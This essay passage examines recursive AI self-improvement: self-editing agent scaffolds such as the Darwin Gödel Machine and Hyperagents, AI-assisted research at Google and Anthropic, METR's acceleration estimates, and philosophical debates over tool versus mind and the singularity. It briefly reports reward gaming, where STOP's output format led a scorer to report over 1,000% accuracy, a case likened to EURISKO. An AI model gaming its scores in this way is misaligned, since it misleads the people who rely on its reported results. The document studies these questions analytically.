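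Harnesses for coding seem to matter less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of harness changed the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points, possibly because ordinary coding harnesses already keep the information a model needs. However, the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the agents processed differed 40-fold. When computing power is scarce, a harness that processes fewer tokens could let a laboratory run many more AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them becomes more capable.

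### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In these comparisons, people designed the scaffolds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had an agent redesign its own. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial, but this one tests each change on programming tasks. The first agent consisted of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then had five steps:

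1. A fixed program chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent wrote the improvement into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The program tested the new agent on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it could still edit code.
5. Any agent that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

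The program chose parents at random, with weights that depended on an agent's score α (between 0 and 1) and its number of working offspring n:

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

A new agent that solved 50% of its tasks was about ten times as likely to become a parent as a new agent that solved 20%, and five times as likely as an equally good agent that already had four offspring. Weak agents therefore still had a small chance of becoming parents, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

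After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents now viewed and edited a few lines at a time instead of whole files, and they made several attempts and chose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

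Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are scores on the smaller sets of tasks used during the runs:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, so each agent edits only the latest version | 23% | 14% |
| No recursion, so the starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Always editing the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
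| Full method | 50% | 38% |

The version without recursion, in which the starting agent made every edit, is the most useful comparison for the dispute over self-improvement. It gained 19 of the full method's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so most of the progress came from an unchanging agent searching for better designs. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 and 10 points. Some of that may come from higher spending, because the SWE-bench run without recursion cost less, at about $10,000. A more direct sign of recursive gain is that 51.3% of new agents could still edit code in the full method, compared with 32.5% in the version without recursion.

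The evolved agents also worked with other models, though unevenly:

| Test | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
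| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the gains generalize. The SWE-bench results support that reading, but the Polyglot results support it only weakly, because the other models gained only about one point. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent gave a higher Polyglot score than 80 rounds of evolution had achieved with o3-mini. On SWE-bench, by contrast, the newer Claude did no better than the older one until it had the evolved scaffold. The contributions of model and scaffold don't simply add up, so we can't assign each a fixed share of an agent's ability.

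### Other agents that edit themselves

An earlier experiment shows more clearly how much the loop depends on the model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that gives a language model some code and a way to score it, asks for better versions and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a separate problem.

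The average result rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the model, but fell with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models. All three began with the same improver, so the weights determined whether self-editing helped or did harm. Like EURISKO, STOP could raise its score without becoming more useful. In one case the new code returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring program calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues said that STOP was not full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changed.

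The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the procedure that proposed its improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction by combining the code that does a task with the code that proposes improvements, so that the agent could edit both. They tried this on predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

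| Version | Predicting acceptance | Designing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Editable task code, fixed improver | 0% | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Both parts editable | 71% | 0.372 |

The first score of 0% is misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and some of the early progress came just from fixing that. The advantage over the hand-customized version was also not statistically significant.

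The better evidence comes from moving the improver to a third task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original improver made little or no progress, while improvers that had evolved on the first two tasks made substantial progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improving code rather than the task code. The evolved improvers had added useful general features, such as a lasting memory and records of what had worked. A scaffold can therefore get better at improving scaffolds, which is the kind of recursion Yudkowsky cared about. But Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that the improvement speeds itself up. The programs that selected parents and scored results also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

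*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of how well an agent's descendants do. This makes sense because an agent can be good at programming without being good at improving programmers. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built on it by letting an agent compare several of its own attempts, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch. The score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% with a fairly small frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

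### Do the gains level off?

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of comparison with a simple model. A scaffold has L features, of which d are faulty, and each task needs k of them to work. The agent then solves this share of tasks:

((L − d)/L)^k

With 100 features and four needed per task, reducing the number of faulty features from 20 to 10 raises the share of tasks that succeed from 41% to 66%. When one task fails, any of its four features could be at fault, but if two failed tasks have only one feature in common, that feature is probably the one to fix. Once the agent has fixed every fault, it has no more improvements to make.

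Real scaffolds have no fixed list of features, because an agent can write new tools. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) hypothesizes that a frozen model sets an eventual ceiling, but that rewriting the scaffold can keep making new changes possible before then. His tests suggest that running more copies does not get around the ceiling. He ran 30 agents from one model family, and there was at least one task that none of them solved. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

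Current results can't show where such a ceiling is. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run, and its paper leaves open whether a longer run would have gone further. The Mendel Gödel Machine finished so close to 100% on Polyglot that the benchmark could measure little further progress. Its scaffold reached 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that figure includes whatever the model could have scored with a simpler scaffold.

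In Yudkowsky's table of levels, a frozen model corresponds to the constant human brain, and most of the scaffold corresponds to the methods and tools that people built up around it. On that reading, these experiments are closer to a fast, small-scale version of human history than to the loop he thought history lacked. The comparison is inexact because a scaffold controls what the model remembers from one step to the next, and no tool controls a human brain that closely. The code could also, in principle, train a new model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that for later work because of the computing power it would need.

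### Methods that moved into the weights

The boundary between model and scaffold also moves, because developers can train a model to do what it once had to be prompted to do. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed step-by-step reasoning as a prompting technique. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way, and OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool.

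Tool use has moved only partly into the model. Developers can train a model to recognize when it needs a calculator and how to call one, but the calculator stays outside. Retrieval moves knowledge out of the model, since a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have it in its weights. Anyone can then correct the fact by editing a document, without retraining the model.

In the ARC Prize comparison, the Standard harness removes the earlier reasoning that OpenAI's models learn in training to rely on. The 37-point gap therefore partly measures how well each harness matches that training, and it might have been smaller for a model trained to rely on written notes.

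Newer models can also build some of their own scaffolding during a task. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, added programs to handle combat and moving guards, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. The survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which also creates tools while fixing software. If models keep getting better at this, a scaffold that took weeks to evolve may help the next model very little, and there are already hints of this in the Polyglot results.

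Developers could also train the next model on the work of the best scaffolded agents, which would carry improvements from the fast loop of rewriting scaffolds into the much slower loop of training models. None of the self-editing agents described here did this, because each kept its model frozen.

### AI as a set of services

If the boundary between an AI and its tools keeps moving, one response is to treat the whole system as tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks they perform. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service in his sense delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time.

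On this view, AI research is itself a collection of services. One might clean data, another propose model designs and a third test them. Each can help improve the others, so the collection can improve recursively without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler still expected people to build agents, but he said in a talk at EA Global that agents "are not central, they are products". A passage quoted on the EA Forum also makes the point that agents need not drive progress.

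The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description well. Each edit was a coding job with a strict time limit, and a fixed program outside the agents decided which ones continued. Hyperagents fit less well because the part that makes improvements also edits itself, though people still chose the tests and set the number of rounds.

The harness comparison gives developers a reason to move away from small, separate services. The Standard harness discarded Astra's reasoning between moves, which made each game more like a series of short jobs. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 points lower with this harness and cost about 50% more to run. Drexler could reply that a whole game is still a bounded task, and that a service may remember whatever it needs until the task ends.

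His view is mainly about whether advanced AI needs a central agent with open-ended goals, and it doesn't imply that progress will be slow. A laboratory made entirely of services could have as high a gain (k) and as short a generation time as a single agent that edits itself.

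## What AI systems improve when they do AI research

Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the software around a model but leave the model itself unchanged. AI companies also use AI systems for some of the work of building the next model. Whether this improves the thinker or only its tools depends on which part of the work the AI does.

| What the AI improves | Example | What the successor gains |
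|---|---|---|
| Code and experiment tools | A program that launches and monitors training runs | Nothing directly, but researchers can test more ideas before training it |
| Chips and kernels (small programs for one often-repeated calculation) | A faster way to multiply matrices | The same training for less time and money |
| Training data and environments | Practice problems with automatic marking | Different knowledge and skills |
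| Learning algorithm and design | A replacement for the transformer | More ability from the same data and computation |

The cases in the first two rows resemble Intel's engineers using design software, although a faster kernel also makes the finished model cheaper to run. Better practice problems give the successor new skills, but it still learns by the same rules. Only the last row is an example of the recursion Yudkowsky described.

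### AlphaEvolve's gains

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that has sped up the training of the models it runs on. Two of the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, a fast one for variety and a stronger one for depth. Automatic tests score each new version, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which versions the models see next. Google put several of the results to use:

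| Target | Gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip | Removes unnecessary bits (no figure given) |

The second row describes a weak feedback loop. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this saved 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel could save at most that 5%. In a three-month training run, a 1% saving makes the next model ready about a day sooner, but doesn't make that model any better at finding further savings.

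The larger benefit may be saving Google's engineers time. According to Google DeepMind, optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

AlphaEvolve has also redesigned a learning procedure, including the rule that adjusts the numbers and the measure of error. The new procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Of AlphaEvolve's results, this comes closest to the last row of the first table, but the procedure searches for multiplication methods and is not used to train Gemini.

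Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its machine-learning models of atomic forces train and run about four times as fast. This speedup is far larger than the 1% gain for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their own systems.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that staff merged into the company's production software, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The code also includes products such as the Claude website, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's work went into its successor. People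 now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

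The figure of 52 is useful for comparing models with one another and with people. Anthropic points out that it isn't a forecast for real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve's 1% came from an older system, but that system also started with code that experts had already optimized.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore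 help researchers avoid some bad choices, but it would be a poor replacement for their judgment.

In one project, Claude worked on a learning method itself, trying to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score the strong model would get if trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, closing half the gap would mean scoring 70. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method then failed to transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where it would have to work to improve a successor.

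Anthropic has also published a graph of Claude's role in the company's AI research and development. According to Naam, it shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of the tasks but completing none by itself. The graph doesn't show what the tasks changed, so much of that 90% could be debugging and speeding up kernels.

The training data row is the hardest to judge. AI systems write and filter training text, but none of these figures measures that work separately.

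### Other tests of AI as a researcher

Cunningham and colleagues report that, in AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize something but often fail at complicated debugging.

Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's ideas. But Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. The second study is more relevant to building a successor, because a highly rated idea can still fail when someone tries it.

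### How much faster Anthropic is moving

None of these tests measures the speed of the whole process. METR tried to measure it during 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to staff, internal data and unreleased models' scores. Its report of 5 November 2026 used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

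If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were also below a doubling. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later report on a Haiku model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

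Employees gave much larger estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily be moving 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, making half of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.8 times as fast.

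Estimates of progress also depend on the index used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd noted that Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend by Epoch AI's public index, but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. He guessed that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. AI research may be improving AI fastest at the kinds of work involved in AI research.

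Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate by themselves, which would be enough to keep the self-improvement loop going even while broad ones lag behind.

Other companies have released hints. *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. It also reports that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. That rating is OpenAI's own risk category and doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

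### Does each improvement pay for the next?

A process can run twice as fast without speeding up any further. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop sustains itself by following one improvement all the way round:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that each doubling of effort brings one doubling of efficiency.
2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
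3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point.

They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said Claude let them produce about four times as much. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Those 16 points doubled effort twice, so 4.5 points bring a little over half a doubling, and the gain k is about 0.56.

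They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure was twofold, k falls to 0.28. But the first step is just as uncertain. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as guessed in the Epoch AI newsletter, each doubling of effort brings about 2.1 doublings of efficiency, and k rises to about 1.2. So k can be above or below 1, depending on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is used. In a note for METR, two of the economists wrote that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

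Naam is more confident that the loop is weak. He estimates that it has a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and this task length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. By comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR's coding tests at tasks that take people three hours.

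These records are good evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI handles real research. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop, because they track whether AI finished a task without help, and METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. A researcher who has to correct an agent twice can still finish in a morning and save days of work. METR's data also suggest that AI progress was accelerating, at least at one company and by that company's index, although Naam argued in September that it showed no sign of doing so.

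### Small gains and new designs

The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it 100 times cheaper cuts the total to $50.5 million, and further progress on that step can never bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as in making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

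In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to AI development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He says that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also doesn't expect more agents to help much, because they are so alike that they tend to try the same things, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them.

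Lambert describes two stages he considers real. In the first, AI automates engineering, so researchers can run more and larger experiments. In the second, it takes over minor experiments and starts choosing settings and even parts of a model's architecture. He doubts that this leads to a third stage in which AI finds new approaches to learning.

Anthropic argues that AI may not need to produce ideas on the scale of the transformer. Such ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Anthropic says Claude does well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* illustrates this with a laboratory of 1,000 people, 800 of whom look for small gains within the current approach. Automating their work could multiply those gains. But if they were already finding most of the available gains, automation might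 only double the yearly improvement or raise it by a fifth.

The history of deep learning suggests that small gains, though they add up, weren't the main source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gained by 2023 to the switch to the transformer alone. An AI that did all the routine work of those years but couldn't have invented the transformer would have sped up only the smaller part of that progress.

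So far, the public evidence that AI systems improve code and experiment tools is strong, and the evidence for kernels and chips is solid but modest. For the learning algorithm, the evidence comes mainly from small experiments in which people framed the problems, and the results didn't carry over well to large models. The loop still depends on people to decide which of the AI's results go into the next model.

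Anthropic may have further evidence that it has not published. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the company redacted the details of what is driving its speedup because they could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Those details would show how much of the gain came from better tools and how much from better ways of learning. McCandlish also said that METR, which saw the details, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

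## Is there a principled line between tool and thinker?

To divide Anthropic's speedup between better tools and better ways of learning, we would need a rule for telling the two apart. Hanson saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to a mind, and Vinding thinks a mind consists entirely of tools. If they are right, there may be no such rule. We can try four possible rules, based on where a thing is, how readily the thinker can use it, how many tasks it helps with, and whether it relaxes the limit on further improvement.

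One test case is an AI model that does AI research. It keeps notes in a file and has a calculator program and a searchable database of papers. Its developers may also move it to faster chips, find a better training algorithm, or use its help to train a successor from scratch. Which of these six things would improve the thinker, and which would only give it a better tool?

### Inside or outside

The simplest rule is that a change improves the thinker if it alters something inside the skull or, for an AI, inside the weights. This rule classifies notes, calculators and databases as tools, as most people would expect, but it can also classify two changes differently when they let a model answer the same questions. Training a model until it has memorized a telephone directory counts as improving the thinker because it changes the weights, while putting the same directory in the model's database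 counts only as improving a tool.

The faster chip is harder to classify. Moving a model to it doesn't change the weights, so the chip looks like a tool. But the chip does the model's thinking much as neurons do a person's, and neurons are part of the thinker. The answer depends on whether the thinker is only the weights or also the hardware that runs them. A better training algorithm is also outside the weights, so it counts as a tool until someone trains a model with it, even though it is the deepest kind of change in Yudkowsky's scheme.

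In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers question whether the location of a process matters to whether it counts as thinking. They imagine three people who have to decide whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. The first rotates the shape mentally, the second can press a button that rotates it on the screen, and the third has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. The implant's rotation seems to be part of that person's thinking. The button sets off the same operation, so why should it count differently?

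Players of the computer game Tetris often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. Pressing the button and turning the shape through 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 to turn it mentally. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside the head.

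### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers' best-known example extends their argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even though nothing inside his head would have been different.

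They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, he trusts what he finds automatically, and he put it there because he had accepted it. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. The internet fails for most people, they think, though some files on a person's own computer might pass. (They listed their names in order of how strongly each believed the thesis, so Chalmers was the less convinced.)

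Under this second rule, something is part of the thinker if it is nearly always available, easy to use and automatically trusted. The AI's notes qualify, as does a calculator that is always loaded. The database may not, since a sensible researcher doesn't trust every paper. The chip easily qualifies because the model can't think without it. But the rule excludes the training algorithm, which a model normally doesn't use after training, and the model's successor, which it may never work with. Changes to these two could do the most for AI progress.

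Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the whole argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are also closely coupled to it, but they aren't part of the muscle.

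The objection works against anyone who argues that Otto's notebook is part of his mind just because he constantly uses it. It is weaker against the comparison with Inga, which depends on what the notebook does. Clark (2006) replied that his critics wanted to refute the friends of the extended mind, or "perhaps merely to terminally embarrass" them. The joke is a little unfair, since no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either.

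Adams and Aizawa also propose their own test, that thinking must involve representations that don't get their meaning from convention. People agreed that "WC" would mean a toilet, but they can't decide by agreement what a group of neurons will represent. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test, and so would an AI's notes and database. The AI's weights might pass, since developers mostly don't decide what each number in a trained network will represent.

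Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information differently from other devices, because brains can use language and recognize faces in varied conditions, while DVD players and digital cameras can't. Language models can now use language, so language use no longer separates brains from machines in general. Adams and Aizawa never claimed that the boundary had to be at the skull. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that they accept extended thinking as a logical possibility.

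The comparison with Inga has its own problem. Kirchhoff's *Extended cognition and constitution* describes it as a choice between "cognitive bloat" and an impasse over how finely to describe what a thing does. If memory is anything that stores information and returns it on request, then a public library may be part of its readers' minds. Requiring every quirk of human memory would exclude the notebook, but also the memory of any AI. We need a description somewhere in between, and the comparison gives us no way to choose one.

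### Wide help and current limits

A third rule sets the boundary aside and counts a change as improving the thinker if it helps with nearly every later task. The calculator doesn't qualify because it helps only with arithmetic. A faster chip does, and so does a better training algorithm once a model has been trained with it. Yudkowsky expected so much from changes to the mind for a similar reason. But a reliable electricity supply would also qualify, since it helps with everything an AI does, and nobody considers it part of the AI's mind. The rule would also exclude some changes to the thinker, such as brain surgery that improved only a person's memory for faces. Finally, generality is a matter of degree, so any cut-off, such as 80% of tasks, would be arbitrary.

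The fourth rule depends on whether the change relaxes whatever currently limits further improvement. Suppose each improvement takes a laboratory 100 hours, of which it spends 70 searching for earlier results, 20 running experiments and 10 deliberating. A database that makes searching ten times faster cuts the total to 37 hours, while a model that deliberates ten times faster cuts it only to 91. In a second laboratory, which spends 10 hours searching and 70 deliberating, the results are reversed.

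| Change | Inside the weights? | Always available, easy to use and trusted? | Helps with nearly every task? | Relaxes the limit when research is short of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | No | Yes | Mostly | Memory between tasks |
| Calculator | No | Yes | No | Exact arithmetic |
| Retrieval database | No | Partly | Partly | Known results |
| Faster chip | No, unless the chip counts as the brain | Yes | Yes | Computing power |
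| Better training algorithm | Only after someone trains a model with it | No | Yes, for models trained with it | Ability gained per unit of training |
| Successor trained from scratch | Yes, but in a new set of weights | No | Yes, if it is more capable | Research skill |

No change gets the same answer in all of the first three columns. The last column doesn't settle the question either, because its answers depend on the laboratory and change over time. Once the first laboratory has its database, searching takes only 7 hours, experiments take the most time, and a second, faster database would hardly help. The fourth rule fails as a definition of a thinker, because it would count a power cable as one whenever electricity ran short. But it is the only one of the four that we can use to predict how much faster the research will go.

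### Does it matter for growth what counts as mind?

Suppose Otto were a scientist. Clark, Chalmers, Adams and Aizawa could all agree on how much he discovers with his notebook and how much less he would discover without it. They would put the same numbers into a growth model and still disagree about where his mind ends. Clark and Chalmers insist that the dispute isn't just about words, because it affects how scientists study thinking. They may be right, but settling it wouldn't change how much Otto discovers.

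The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their argument into two parts. One is about processing, such as the work done by a calculator that someone always keeps clipped on. The other, which she considers more contentious, is about whether beliefs can lie outside the brain. This second part hardly matters to self-improvement, which depends on what the person and the calculator can work out together.

The definition of a mind can still influence a forecast by changing what history is a precedent for. If civilization is a mind, as Chollet says, then history is an example of a mind improving itself for thousands of years. If only brains are minds, it is an example of what unchanged minds can do with better tools. Each side can get the precedent it wants by choosing a definition, so the definition shouldn't count as evidence. A better question is which inputs improved during that historical growth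 and which stayed the same.

Chalmers's views show that the two questions are separate. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) lists extended minds as one possible route to greater-than-human intelligence, since a brain in a sophisticated enough environment might far exceed an unaided one. But Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's design may limit what it can understand. So someone who counts Otto's notebook as part of Otto's mind can still think that his brain will limit that mind.

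### Extendible methods

Chalmers avoids drawing a line between tool and thinker by classifying methods of making intelligent systems. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a better simulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers who had used it to build a human-level AI could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

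The important distinction is whether the same route leads to another improvement, whatever the system consists of. A calculator that already gives exact answers has little room to improve. Adding to a database stops helping once it holds everything worth looking up. Chips are tools if classified by location, yet chip-making has been extendible for decades. Improving the simulation of a brain soon stops helping, even though a simulated brain is surely a thinker.

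A method that people can extend once won't necessarily produce an explosion. Chalmers's argument also needs the proportionality thesis, that the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next, which he considers the most promising premise for opponents to challenge. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th exceeds 100 times the starting level.

He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity, G, such that systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. Programming ability might be one such capacity. The explosion matters only if abilities we care about, such as doing science, increase along with G, which he regards as an open question. This version doesn't need the concept of a thinker, but it still assumes proportionate growth in G.

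### Thorstad's objection, and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges that assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several factors of ten. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical resources run out, and performance rises much more slowly than computing power.

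Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that this "fishing-out" is a feature of problems rather than of the agents who work on them, so an AI will also find the easy improvements first. If he is right, improving the thinker doesn't replenish the supply of easy improvements. He grants that AIs would cope better with the growing amount that researchers have to know.

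Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that Alan Turing, who wasn't enormously more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

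The first of these answers is strong. Suppose each generation of AI improves on the last by 10% in one sequence, while in another the improvement starts at 10% but shrinks by a twentieth each time. After five generations, the first sequence has reached 1.61 times its starting level and the second 1.54, too close for anyone to tell which sequence they are in. After 49 generations, the first has reached 107 times its starting level and the second only 6 times, and the second will never get much past 7.

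Thorstad makes a similar point about population. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern of growth continued. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

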